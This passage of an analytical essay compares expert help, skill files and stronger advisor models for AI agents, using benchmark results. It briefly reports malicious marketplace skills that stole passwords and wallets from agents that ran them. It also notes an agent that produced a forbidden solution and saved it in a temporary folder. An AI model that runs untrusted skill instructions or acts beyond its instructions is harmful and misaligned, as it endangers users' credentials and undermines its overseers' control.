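The result also depends on the model. When Cho and colleagues repeated the first study with Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model, the experts' own guide did better than anything the model extracted from the conversations.

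### Physicians and a more accurate machine

The strongest teams beat the AI in the data-science competition, but in diagnosis an AI system is well ahead of physicians who work alone. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark built from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case opens with a few sentences about the patient. The physician or AI then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

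Microsoft's MAI-DxO system has a single language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, and another picks tests that would distinguish between them. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to poor-value tests, and the last checks the others' work for consistency.

Microsoft announced the latest results for its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), alongside a paper in *Science*. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the hard cases. Physicians found it in 36% with access to textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The gap was smaller in another test of emergency diagnosis, where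 an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and physicians in 55% (Semafor, *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses*, 2026).

The 36% probably understates what an agent could get from a well-chosen expert. The physicians were generalists working alone on hard cases from across medicine, and EconoTimes notes that Microsoft did not compare its system with teams of specialists. An agent that suspected a rare blood disease could ask a haematologist. But access to references seems to explain much of the physicians' score, and an agent could read many of the same references.

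Even so, these results show that an agent should not always trust the human. If MAI-DxO adopted a generalist's diagnosis on every hard case, its accuracy would fall from 83% to 36%.

### How a less accurate expert can help

One way is to supply information that the agent lacks. MAI-DxO starts each case with a few sentences and gets everything else from the Gatekeeper, which does not interpret test results or offer a diagnosis. Similarly, a relative who could not diagnose the patient may change the diagnosis by mentioning that the patient has just returned from abroad. The client who wanted to count "quick pit stops" could also supply missing information without being able to do the agent's task.

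An expert can also help by making different mistakes from the system. If MAI-DxO's errors on the hard cases were independent of the physicians' errors, both would be wrong on 0.17 × 0.64, or about 11%, of cases. At least one would be right on the other 89%, so always choosing the correct diagnosis when either had it would raise the system's accuracy by six points. If the physicians were right only on cases that the system also got right, they could not improve its accuracy. The actual gain is probably between zero and six points, because a case that is hard for one is likely to be hard for the other.

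### When the advice is wrong

To benefit from an expert who makes different mistakes, an agent has to accept good corrections and reject bad ones. Let *p* be the agent's accuracy alone and *e* the expert's, and suppose again that their errors are independent. The expert can rescue a share (1 − *p*)*e* of the cases, where the agent was wrong and the expert is right, and can spoil a share *p*(1 − *e*), where the reverse is true. If the agent accepts good corrections with probability *α* and bad ones with probability *β*, its accuracy changes by:

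(1 − *p*)*eα* − *p*(1 − *e*)*β*

The change is positive when *α*/*β* exceeds the agent's odds of being right, *p*/(1 − *p*), divided by the expert's odds, *e*/(1 − *e*). The table applies this condition to the three medical comparisons.

| Cases | AI alone | Physicians | AI with perfect choices between the two | Needed ratio *α*/*β* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cases (Microsoft) | 83% | 36% | 89% | 8.7 |
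| Emergency cases (Microsoft) | 80% | 47% | 89% | 4.5 |
| Emergency cases (OpenAI model) | 67% | 55% | 85% | 1.7 |

On the hard cases, advice would help only if the system were almost nine times as likely to accept a good correction as a bad one. In the OpenAI comparison, where physicians were nearly as accurate as the model, the system would need only a modest ability to tell good advice from bad, and the possible gain is three times as large as on the hard cases. When the expert is more accurate than the agent, as the Minecraft players presumably were, the agent benefits even if it accepts all the advice.

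Agents can make expert help more likely to pay off by asking only when they are unsure, because *p* is then their accuracy on the cases they ask about. If an agent is right on only 30% of those cases, a physician who is right on 36% of them would help slightly even if the agent accepted every answer. This is another reason calibration matters, since an agent that asks about the wrong cases wastes the expert's time and risks replacing correct answers with wrong ones.

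Irrelevant advice may do little harm to a capable model. In one of Cho and colleagues' checks, GPT-4o received tips on correcting students' writing, labeled as knowledge that expert mathematics teachers use. Its tutoring replies scored 0.6 points lower with one set of tips, and 0.3 lower with the other, than with the best mathematics guide. Judging by the published differences, they were still no worse than with no guide. Weaker models may be easier to mislead. Claude 3 Haiku's replies were significantly worse with the three-step guide it had drawn from the conversations than with no guide.

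The writing tips were off-topic but not false. False advice about the task itself, such as the wrong dose of the right drug, is probably more dangerous because it doesn't look out of place. An agent that asks because it lacks knowledge will also struggle to judge the answer, since it might not have needed to ask if it could reliably recognise the right dose.

Bad advice does the least harm when the agent can test it. The data scientists tried the AI's suggestions on data they had set aside and dropped the ones that lowered accuracy. An agent could test human suggestions the same way, and a bad one would waste only one trial. Bad advice is even safer in mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, because it can waste time but cannot make a false proof pass. But a physician's wrong suggestion may lead to a needless biopsy before anyone discovers the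 mistake.

Testing has limits even in data science. Some participants distrusted their own test results and chose the model with the lower score. An agent that accepted advice only when the score rose would never make that choice. When test results are in doubt, the agent has to rely on the expert's reasons or track record.

### Simulated people and real ones

Results from experiments with simulated people depend on how closely each model resembles the person it stands for. A model resembles the person most closely when that person's job is to look up recorded facts. Nori and colleagues had physicians review 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies for mistakes such as giving away the diagnosis or reporting tests that nobody had ordered. The physicians flagged eight replies as possible problems and, after discussion, decided that none had revealed the diagnosis.

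At first, the Gatekeeper answered "Not Available" when the case file did not contain a finding. Physicians and models could infer from this that they were on the wrong track, a clue they would not get from a real patient. The researchers therefore had the Gatekeeper invent plausible results that fit the rest of the case. A simulated client who replies only "irrelevant question", as in HiL-Bench, may give agents similar unintended clues about which details matter.

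Models are less reliable substitutes for human experts when the job calls for judgement. Cho and colleagues asked eight experienced tutors to grade some of the replies that GPT-4o had graded. Agreement between the tutors and GPT-4o was 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The automatic grades are therefore less dependable for usefulness, which matters most to a child learning mathematics.

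Their two studies also allow a rough comparison of GPT-4o with human novices, because they used the same kinds of guide. Both did best with the free-format guide drawn from conversations, so testing only the model would have identified the best guide for people. For both, the other two GPT-4o guides did not clearly differ from the experts' guide.

The same researcher would have underestimated how much people needed a guide. Without one, the human novices scored 0.84 points below the experts. GPT-4o without a guide scored about the same as the experts, although its average included the grade for sounding human. A simulation can therefore rank different kinds of help correctly and still give a wrong estimate of how much each one adds.

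Testing an agent with a model in the expert's role could overstate or understate how much a real expert would help. A simulated expert replies at once, never gets tired or annoyed, and may have the exact answers, as in HiL-Bench. Real advice can be as loose as the Minecraft players' was, so an agent that does well with a simulated expert may do worse with a real one. But a real expert can also volunteer something the agent did not think to ask about, which HiL-Bench's simulated human never does. That may be the most useful thing an expert can offer an agent that doesn't know what it is missing.

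## Can written guidance or a stronger model take the expert's place?

Human experts are slow, expensive and sometimes less accurate than the agent that asks them. Instead of asking an expert during the task, an agent can use guidance that an expert wrote beforehand, or it can consult a stronger model. On SkillsBench, a benchmark of 87 specialised tasks, written guidance raised agents' average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. In a test on software problems, advice from a stronger model raised a cheap agent's success rate from 18% to 48%. But written guidance covers only what its author foresaw, and a stronger model may lack the same rare knowledge that the agent lacks.

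### How an agent finds a skill file

A skill file is really a folder. Its main document, SKILL.md, gives a name and a short description, then instructions. The folder can also hold other documents and programs. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares a skill to an onboarding guide for a new employee.

The agent reads the folder in stages. At the start, its input includes only the name and description of each installed skill. If one looks relevant to the task, the agent opens that skill's main document, which may refer to more detailed ones. Anthropic's skill for PDF documents, for example, keeps its instructions for filling in forms in a separate document, so an agent with no form to fill in never reads them. The folder also contains a program that lists the fields in a form, and the agent can run it without reading its code. Because most of the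 material stays unread, a skill can hold far more than would fit in the model's input.

Skill files therefore lie between training and live help. An expert supplies the knowledge in advance and any number of agents can use it, as with training, but an agent takes it in only when a task calls for it, as with live help. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes skills as procedural memory, meaning knowledge of how to do something, whereas retrieval mostly supplies facts. Skill writers don't have to be programmers. According to Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills*, analysts and other domain experts already write skills to record how they work.

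Skill files also avoid a weakness of on-demand help. Before an agent can ask a person, it has to notice that it lacks expertise, and there are usually few clues. It can open a skill file just by noticing that the file's subject matches its task. For example, an agent that has to make a stone pickaxe in Minecraft would probably open a file on mining before it made any mistake, and could read there that it should dig down. But a file only helps with problems that somebody foresaw, while a person can respond to the agent's particular situation.

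### What expert-written files add

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains tasks from eight fields. Most of the tasks would take a human specialist between one and four hours. Each comes with skill files that contributors took from public collections or based on their own experience. The files are allowed to explain how to handle a class of problems but must not give the answer to the task. The task instructions never mention the files, so the agent has to find them itself. A program checks the result.

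The researchers tested 18 combinations of model and harness, running each task three times with the files and three times without. All 18 scored higher with the files, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The top scorer, GPT-5.5 in the OpenHands harness, rose from 51.5% to 67.3%.

The gains varied by field. In natural science, the files raised average success from 42.0% to 70.8%, eliminating about half of the failures. In mathematics, they raised it from 45.7% to 55.4%, eliminating about 18% of the failures. Li and colleagues suggest that files help most where training data contains few accounts of the specialised procedures. That fits the idea of long-tail knowledge, but they did not measure how much training text covers each field, and there were only 14 tasks in natural science and 8 in mathematics.

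One science task was to identify flooding at monitoring stations from records of American rivers. Without the file, agents mostly applied a simple threshold or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and succeeded in 1.9% of runs. The file named the US Geological Survey's standard distribution, the Log-Pearson Type III, and explained how to calculate it. With the file, agents succeeded in 68.5% of runs. The models' training data very likely covered this distribution, so the file may have helped mainly by pointing them to the right method, much as a player's advice to dig down helped the Minecraft agent.

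Another task was to analyse hedge funds' holdings from the reports they file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. No model completed it without the file, which explained where to find the reports, how to read them and how to compare one quarter with the next. With the file, agents succeeded in 68.5% of runs.

A company should probably expect less than the average gain of 16.6 points from installing skill files for its ordinary work. The benchmark's reviewers rejected tasks on which the files made no measurable difference, and they chose unusually good files, which average 10.1 on their 12-point scale, compared with 6.2 for publicly available skills. Some of the most helpful files also specified details that the checking programs inspect, such as the exact format of the output. In real work, the equivalent details would be a client's expectations, which an outside author might not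 know.

Publicly available skills can also be dangerous, because an agent may follow their instructions and run their programs. Jiang and colleagues describe an attack in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills entered a large marketplace and stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. An organisation that replaces its own expert with a public skill therefore needs someone to check the skill.

### When written guidance gets in the way

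Success fell on 13 of the 87 tasks when agents had the files, by at most 7.4 points. Li and colleagues examined some of these runs and found that the guidance was often correct in principle but unsuitable for the task. Some files prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would do. Others led the agent to abandon its own better approach or to use software it couldn't get to work.

An expert who knew the details of the task might have recommended the simple method. A file can do this only if its author states when the full procedure is unnecessary, which Li and colleagues recommend. They also suggest including a simpler fallback.

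Longer files don't seem to help more. Tasks with short or medium-length files gained about 20 points, while the five tasks with the longest files gained only 0.7. Five tasks are too few to prove much, and they may differ from the others in other ways. Still, the pattern suggests that an expert who tries to write down everything may produce a less useful guide than one who chooses what to include. Choosing is easier in a live conversation, where the expert can see which part the agent needs.

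### Files that agents write for themselves

Li and colleagues tested whether an agent can write a useful skill file, using three combinations of model and harness. One agent read the task and wrote a skill file without solving the task, and then a fresh agent tried to solve it with that file. Compared with having no file, success fell by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

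The researchers read a small sample of runs to find out why. In 10 of 12 runs with GPT-5.5 and Gemini, the second agent never opened the file. With Claude, both agents worked in the same environment, and writing the file sometimes took effort away from the task. In one run, the first agent produced a correct result but saved it in a temporary folder because its instructions forbade it to solve the task.

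Some files also stated errors as fact. One task required the mass of an object from a 3D scan. The agent that wrote the file said the coordinates were in millimetres and included a program to convert them. Both agents that used the file ran the program without questioning it, and their answers were wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The expert's file included a warning against this assumption. However, the benchmark's designers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, which makes the example less clear-cut.

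These reasons don't fully explain the drop. An unopened file should leave the success rate unchanged, which can explain why GPT-5.5 and Gemini didn't improve, but not a loss of more than 11 points. Other experiments found smaller effects, including a negligible gain in investment management. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that self-written files don't help, but less clear that they do harm.

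The lack of a gain is unsurprising, because a file that an agent writes from its own knowledge adds no new information. The agent needs another source, such as the results of its own attempts.

### Files that improve through practice

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SkillEvolver* that hiring a specialist to write a guidance file for every long-tail task is too slow and expensive, so they have an agent write the file after practising. The agent tries a training version of the task four times, using a deliberately different strategy each time, then writes the file based on the differences between its successes and failures. A separate agent checks the file for answers copied from the training version, and the cycle repeats once. The final test uses another version of the task.

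With Claude Opus 4.6, 56.8% of runs succeeded using the resulting files, compared with 43.6% using the human-curated files and 29.9% using no file.

*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) goes further. Its improving agent starts from a file that names the task but contains no specific guidance. The agent reads the log of an attempt, identifies a cause of failure, revises the file and tests the result. It can make up to four revisions per task and can adopt only those that a separate reviewer approves. Its instructions for improving files are also a skill file, which it had already improved by the same method. The success rate was 60.7% with that earlier self-improvement and 55.9% without it.

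The table gives the percentage of successful runs on 83 SkillsBench tasks, all with the model GPT-6 Luna.

| Field | Tasks | No file | Human-curated file | Skill∞ file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 14 | 40.0 | 47.1 | 65.7 |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 51.4 | 68.6 | 51.4 |
| Natural science | 14 | 50.0 | 67.1 | 57.1 |
| Finance and economics | 9 | 28.9 | 37.8 | 26.7 |
| Office work | 14 | 68.6 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
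| Media production | 9 | 55.6 | 68.9 | 84.4 |
| Industrial systems | 11 | 23.6 | 41.8 | 47.3 |
| Mathematics | 5 | 36.0 | 40.0 | 92.0 |
| All | 83 | 45.5 | 56.4 | 60.7 |

The automatically improved Skill∞ files beat the human-curated ones by 4.3 points overall, but the five mathematics tasks account for about three of those points. The human-curated files did better in natural science, cybersecurity and finance, and in the last two the Skill∞ files were no better than having no file. The Skill∞ files' overall lead also held with another model and with another harness.

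The two kinds of file seem to contain different knowledge. On 19 tasks that agents never completed alone or with the human-curated files, the Skill∞ files led to success in 30.5% of runs. On tasks that agents never completed alone but completed at least 40% of the time with the human-curated files, the success rate with the Skill∞ files was 29.2%. These groupings exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because Tao and colleagues sorted the tasks by the human-curated files' results. Even so, a developer who can use both has reason to start from the expert's file and improve it through practice.

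### What the improving agent learned from

Skill∞ had much better feedback than most workers get. For each task, it had a practice version with an automatic test, and it could read both the test and a reference solution. In one task, the agent had to export the parts of a 3D scene, and its first attempt failed because it assigned some parts to the wrong groups. The agent improving the skill file found the grouping rule in the program that had generated the correct answers and added it to the file. Agents failed all five final tests before this change and passed all five afterwards.

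The final tests used different versions of the tasks, so the agent had learned something reusable. But the comparison with people is unequal because they wrote guidance for a whole class of problems, independently of the benchmark, while Skill∞ tailored each file to a single task after seeing the solution to another version of it.

Such feedback exists in some ordinary work. Software teams write automatic tests, and an insurer has past claims it now knows to be fraudulent. A legal opinion or a treatment plan may have no automatic test, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their method applies only where a program can score the results reliably.

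Where tests and reference solutions don't exist, someone who understands the subject has to create them. The method therefore changes the expert's job more than it eliminates it. Instead of explaining how to do the work, the expert provides solved examples and a way to check new solutions. That may suit experts with tacit knowledge, such as the mathematics tutors, because people can often solve a case more easily than they can explain how they did it.

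### Skill files in investment management

*FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) tested nine models on 12 kinds of task in investment management, such as choosing a portfolio, estimating losses in a financial crisis and extracting figures from company accounts. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit on many tasks. The average, excluding one model that scored zero throughout, rose from 0.366 without skill files to 0.528 with expert-written ones. Files that agents wrote for themselves added 0.005 and roughly doubled the amount of text a typical run used.

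The expert skill files helped with some tasks but not others. They raised the agents' score from 0.247 to 0.719 on finding the best portfolio without restrictions, but the score for extracting standard figures from company accounts stayed at 0.68. Agents could already search the accounts without a skill file, and the task then required only simple arithmetic.

Much of the improvement probably came from software rather than knowledge. To choose a portfolio from 30 shares, an agent needs a table of 900 numbers that describes how their prices move together. Models tend to make small errors when copying so many numbers, and these errors change the answer. The skills included programs that received the numbers directly and did the calculation. Agents without the skills had neither the written instructions nor these programs, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Bek and colleagues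 say that separating the two effects would require testing agents with only the instructions, only the programs, both, and neither.

A financial expert answering questions by text could explain the method but could not correct numbers that the agent had copied wrongly. A skill file can help with these copying errors. Bek and colleagues' results therefore provide little evidence about whether the agents lacked an investor's judgement.

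The benefit of the expert files also depended on the harness. In the main test, the files raised GLM-5.1's score only from 0.274 to 0.285, but in a second harness they raised it from 0.397 to 0.779. Bek and colleagues suggest that the second harness made the programs easier to use because agents could call them directly instead of finding them in a folder. An organisation that gets no benefit from an expert's file should therefore check how its agents receive the file before concluding that they need a live expert.

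### Advice from a stronger model

Unlike a file, an advisor model can respond to the agent's situation. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) introduced a ready-made version in April, which calls the cheaper model the "executor". According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the advisor reads the whole conversation and replies with a plan or correction, typically 400 to 700 tokens long. The executor then continues. The arrangement saves money when most steps are routine but a good plan is important. Anthropic notes that it makes less sense when every step needs the stronger model's full ability.

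The executor normally decides when to call the advisor, so it needs to recognise its own difficulties. In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) instead gave this decision to a small separate program called ARIA. ARIA can call the advisor before the executor's next instruction, when progress has stalled, or just before the executor submits its work. The advisor's reply goes into the next instruction, but the executor remains in control.

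ARIA decides whether to consult the advisor based only on how far the work has progressed (four stages), whether recent output contains errors (yes, no, or no output yet), and whether the advisor has already helped (yes or no). It does not use the executor's confidence. The three factors give 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible situations. During training, ARIA tries both consulting and not consulting, and records the average result that follows each choice in each situation. Afterwards, it makes whichever choice did better in that situation.

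The result it tries to maximise is:

*G* = *Y* − *λ* × (*c*/*Δ*) × *N*

Here *Y* is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, *N* is the number of consultations, *c* is the average cost of one consultation, and *Δ* is the average cost per task of consulting at every opportunity. The researchers choose *λ*, the penalty for consulting throughout a task, measured in solved tasks, and set it to 0.10 in the main test. If consulting at every opportunity costs five times as much as one consultation, each consultation lowers *G* by 0.10/5 = 0.02. Asking is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than two percentage points, which is similar to the decision rule for questions to people.

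The table shows results on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in open-source software. The executor was Gemini 3 Flash and the advisor was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each figure is an average of three runs.

| Who decides when to consult | Success | Cost | Consultations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (executor works alone) | 18.0% | $11.48 | 0 |
| The model that coordinates the work | 29.3% | $15.77 | 0.41 |
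| Chance | 28.0% | $17.33 | 2.53 |
| Rule: at every opportunity, at most 4 times | 34.0% | $21.39 | up to 4 |
| Rule: at the start, at the end and when stalled | 41.3% | $21.50 | 2.75 |
| ARIA | 48.0% | $22.09 | 2.78 |
| Rule: at every opportunity, at most 10 times | 54.7% | $27.81 | up to 10 |
| Nobody (advisor does all the work) | 62.0% | $45.90 | – |

ARIA closed about two-thirds of the gap between the executor and the advisor at less than half the cost of using the advisor alone. Timing made a large difference. ARIA's success rate was 20 points higher than that of a version that consulted the advisor at random times, although ARIA consulted it only slightly more often.

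More than half of ARIA's consultations on these tasks came just before submission. The version that consulted at every opportunity often used up its four consultations before then, which may be why it did worse. A check before submission is valuable because it doesn't depend on the executor noticing a problem. Human experts could also check polished work for hidden flaws at that stage.

ARIA's lead over the simple rule of asking at the start, at the end and when stalled is less certain. The 6.7-point difference is 10 successes in 150 runs, which could easily be due to chance. On Terminal-Bench, a varied set of command-line tasks, the two tied at 34.7%, above the executor's 21.3% and below the advisor's 51.3%. On simulated customer service for a telephone company, ARIA reached 93.3% and the simple rule reached 83.3%. A developer might reasonably start with the rule and train a controller only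 for work that repeats often enough for it to learn from.

When the coordinating model could decide whether to consult the advisor, it again did so too rarely, less than once every two tasks, and usually late. This is more evidence that agents with on-demand help may score low because they seldom request it, not because the help is poor.

The executor didn't always follow well-timed advice. Sowietzki and colleagues used a language model to sort ARIA's remaining failures on SWE-bench by main cause, and ignored advice accounted for 58%. People who checked a sample confirmed that relevant advice had reached the executor, which had not acted on it. Agents could also ignore a human expert's advice, so an organisation that pays for expert time should check that its agents use the answers.

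### Training a small agent to use advice

Another option is to train the executor itself. Sowietzki and colleagues describe SWE-Protégé, a 2026 project that trains a small software-engineering agent to recognise when it needs a stronger model's help and to act on the help it receives. ARIA's executor often lacked the second skill.

*Learning to Ask* (Kim, Li and Lee, 2026) points out that SWE-Protégé's training penalises every run in which the agent never consults the stronger model, even if the agent could have succeeded alone. This makes sense if the agent tends to ask too little and getting advice takes little time or money. It would be a poor way to train an agent to consult people, because the agent would learn to interrupt them on easy tasks.

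Kim and colleagues' own method is more selective. They first tested small models without special training and found that these models often consulted the advisor less as problems became harder. The advisor sees only the question in this setup, and many of the models' questions left out information it needed. Consulting the advisor often lowered the models' accuracy.

The training then has three stages. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model tries each problem 16 times alone. It later earns a reward for asking about problems it solved at most 12 times, and for not asking about the rest. In the second stage, a separate copy of the model learns to write the question. It earns a reward only if the question makes sense by itself, the reply stays within a length limit, and the final answer is correct. In the third stage, the first model learns to work with the replies. The trained system offered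 a better balance of accuracy and cost than earlier methods in mathematics and programming.

The cut-off of 12 successes in 16 attempts is a 75% success rate, so the model asks for help quite readily. To train an agent to consult human experts, a developer could use the same method with a lower cut-off. The question-writing stage would matter even more, because a person can't read a long log as quickly as an advisor model can.

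### Which gaps each substitute can fill

The table shows what each substitute can be expected to supply, given these results and the different ways an agent can fall short.

| What the agent lacks | Skill file | Advisor model |
|---|---|---|
| A rare fact or rule | Yes, if the author included it | Sometimes, since larger models know more rare facts |
| A strategy for a familiar situation | Yes | Often |
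| A strategy for an unforeseen situation | Rarely | Yes, if it can work one out |
| Tacit know-how | Partly, especially from solved examples | Only what it learned in training |
| A company's standing rules or definitions | Yes, if somebody writes them down | Only if they appear in its input |
| A client's unstated intention | No | No |
| Reasoning ability | Partly, through programs | Yes |

A person can put knowledge that no model has into a file. An advisor model lacks this source and was trained on much the same kind of text as the agent. It often comes from the same company too, as in the tests of ARIA. Kandpal and colleagues found that separately collected training datasets tend to underrepresent the same facts, so even an advisor from another company may have many of the same gaps.

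A larger advisor will still fill some knowledge gaps, but even the best models miss most of the hardest questions in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. In SkillsBench, for example, no model completed the hedge-fund task alone, so using the strongest one as an advisor would probably have helped little. When models were given a file that explained the procedure, most runs succeeded.

On less specialised tasks, a stronger model can help more than a file. GPT-5.5 in OpenHands completed 51.5% of SkillsBench tasks without any files, more than eight of the other combinations completed with them. ARIA probably succeeded on software problems for a similar reason. Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at reasoning about code than Gemini 3 Flash, and both models could read everything they needed to know about the software.

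An advisor could make matters worse when the missing knowledge is private. If an agent asks how short a "quick pit stop" is, a strong model can give a sensible figure with a convincing explanation. The agent would then have less reason to ask the client, and the count would still be wrong.

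## Can one answer serve many later tasks?

An expert's answer can help later agents if someone trains the model on it or stores it as a written rule. Both methods have improved agents' results in experiments with simulated experts. In one, a model trained on such answers solved 82% of school arithmetic problems by itself, up from 73%. In another, rules written by a stronger model raised success in all 16 combinations of agent and benchmark. But some saved answers help only when the same task comes up again, and agents often keep following a stored rule after it stops being true.

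### Training answers into the weights

In *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) present HILA, a system that learns both when to ask an expert and how to manage without one. Three copies of the same model work on a question over three rounds. In each round, every copy sees the question, its own latest solution and the others' solutions. It then chooses to adopt another copy's solution, write a new one, or defer, which means adopting the expert's answer.

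One of the two training loops teaches the model when to defer. An action earns one point if it leads to the right answer. Writing a new solution carries a small penalty, and deferring carries a larger one, for which Yang and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.5. With a deferral penalty of 0.3, deferring beats adopting another copy's solution only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 30 percentage points. The model learns from these rewards through GRPO, the algorithm that also trained the Minecraft agent's questioning module.

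The other loop keeps the expert's answers. Whenever the model defers, the system saves the question together with the expert's reasoning and answer. Fine-tuning then makes the model more likely to produce the same text itself, by minimising:

*L* = −Σ log P(*tᵢ* | *s*, *t*₁, …, *tᵢ*₋₁)

Here *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on are the tokens of the expert's answer, and *s* is the situation in which the model deferred. The model used about 2,000 expert answers in this loop. These came from situations in which it had asked for help, so its requests also determined what it learned from.

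The main tests used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with GPT-4o-mini as the stand-in for the human expert. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and, in brackets, the share of decisions in which a copy deferred. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, AMC contains mathematics competition problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

| Training | GSM8K | AMC | MMLU |
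|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.15 (29%) | 33.33 (24%) | 68.30 (19%) |
| When to defer | 88.38 (26%) | 32.50 (20%) | 70.47 (15%) |
| When to defer, plus expert answers | 89.86 (17%) | 35.83 (12%) | 73.62 (5%) |

With both loops, the system asked for help much less often and still became slightly more accurate. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model had absorbed some of the expert's ability. This is plausible because learning when to defer had changed little on its own.

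The deferral figures overstate the model's independence, though, because they count decisions, not questions. With three copies of the model and three rounds, each question can involve up to nine decisions. If these were independent, a 5% deferral rate would mean at least one request to the expert on about 37% of MMLU questions. The true share is probably lower, because requests tend to cluster on hard questions. Once one copy has the expert's answer, the others can also adopt it without deferring. The share of MMLU decisions in which a copy adopted another's solution rose from 47% to 74% during training, so some of the fall in deferral may reflect better sharing of the expert's answers.

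### What the retrained model kept

Yang and colleagues ran a better test of retention by giving the retrained model only the questions, without the expert or the other copies.

| Test | Original model alone | Retrained model alone | Full system with expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 72.76% | 82.11% | 89.86% |
| AMC | 8.03% | 10.84% | 35.83% |
| MMLU | 57.99% | 61.58% | 73.62% |

On GSM8K, the retrained model kept more than half of the full system's advantage over the original model, but on AMC it kept about a tenth. The full system scored 33.33% on AMC before training, so nearly all of its advantage there came from having an expert to ask and other copies to work with. Working with other copies matters too. In DyLAN, an existing method in which several models cooperate without an expert, the original model scored 19.68% on AMC and the retrained one 25.30%.

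The AMC scores also seem to come from different sets of questions. Every score for a model without an expert is a multiple of 1/249, while every score for the full system is a multiple of 1/120. In a side study whose scores are also multiples of 1/120, the original model got 16.67%, about twice its score in the main table. The gap between 10.84% and 35.83% is therefore probably too large, though there is no reason to think it would disappear on a shared set of questions. The retrained model's own gain is from 20 to 27 correct answers out of 249, which could easily be chance.

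So the AMC result is good evidence that this system still needed its expert, and gives almost no sign that the model had learned competition mathematics. It doesn't show that models can't retain such knowledge, because this model had little to learn from. GPT-4o-mini solved only 39% of the AMC problems itself, which made it a poor source of correct answers, and its 2,000 answers were spread over several subjects.

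The GSM8K gain is more convincing, but it may have been possible without an expert. The practice questions came from GSM8K's training set, which includes worked solutions. Yang and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning on those solutions would have worked as well.

None of these benchmarks tests long-tail knowledge. School arithmetic is among the best-documented subjects, so a model that improves at it after studying a stronger model's solutions probably got better at using what it already knew. A rare rule is harder to teach this way. Chang and colleagues found that models tend to forget a fact they see only once, so developers would probably have to generate many versions of an expert's explanation, as Han and colleagues did with their documents.

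### Stronger experts and real people

Yang and colleagues also tested the system with different experts before training it. The table compares the system's score with each expert's own score on AMC, where the choice of expert mattered most.

| Simulated expert | Expert alone, AMC | System, AMC | System, GSM8K | System, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.50% | 17.50% | 83.33% | 66.84% |
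| GPT-4o-mini | 39.17% | 33.33% | 88.15% | 68.30% |
| GPT-4o | 46.67% | 36.67% | 89.76% | 72.28% |

On competition problems, the system performed about as well as its expert or somewhat worse. These results measure the value of live help. Yang and colleagues did not report whether a model trained on a stronger expert's answers also retains more of what it learns. An organisation would need to know this before paying for stronger experts.

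In the side study, 20 PhD students from technical subjects replaced the expert. They wrote their answers in advance, and the system supplied one when a copy deferred. The students were right on 97.5% of the AMC problems, yet the system with their help solved only 61.67%, compared with 33.33% when GPT-4o was the expert. On the selected GSM8K problems, the students were right 95% of the time and the system 78.67%. The copies evidently failed to request or adopt many of the students' correct answers.

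When the system instead gave the copies a student's full reasoning at the start, with GPT-4o available for later requests, the GSM8K score rose to 90.67% and the AMC score to 65.83%. With a short hint at the start, the AMC score was only 34.17%. If an answer already exists, it seems better to give it to the agent at the start than to wait for the agent to ask. But each student's answer was for the same question the copies were working on, so the study doesn't show whether it would have helped with the next one.

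### Storing the answer as a rule

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) points out that retraining a model to keep an answer requires training equipment, risks damaging what the model already knows, and calls for a new round of evaluation and safety testing after each update. A written rule avoids all three problems because the model stays unchanged and reads the rule when needed.

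SynAct, a method Liu and colleagues introduced in October 2026, produces such rules with very little of the expert's time. The agent first tries up to 50 practice tasks, eight times each. A program then searches these runs for decisions that seem to matter and selects at most one per task. The expert reads all the selected decisions together and writes a "convention" of two to four lines for the agent to follow and an "antipattern", a sentence describing the mistake that the convention prevents. After that, the agent works without the expert.

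In one test, the agent played a text-based crafting game, and the expert received 49 decisions in about 27,000 characters. The resulting convention was to check for every ingredient before crafting, work out the total quantities at the start, never repeat a command more than twice, and make intermediate items first. The antipattern was trying to craft without the ingredients.

This rule doesn't mention any items from the practice tasks, so the agent can use it on any recipe. Most people could give the same sensible advice without having played the game. Like some of the skill files in SkillsBench, the rule probably helped by prompting the agent to use knowledge it already had.

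### Finding the decisions that matter

The program looks for moments when several runs reached the same situation and then did different things. It scores each one by mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Here the two things are the action *A* that the agent chose and the outcome *O* at the end of the run:

*I*(*A*; *O*) = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A* | *O*)

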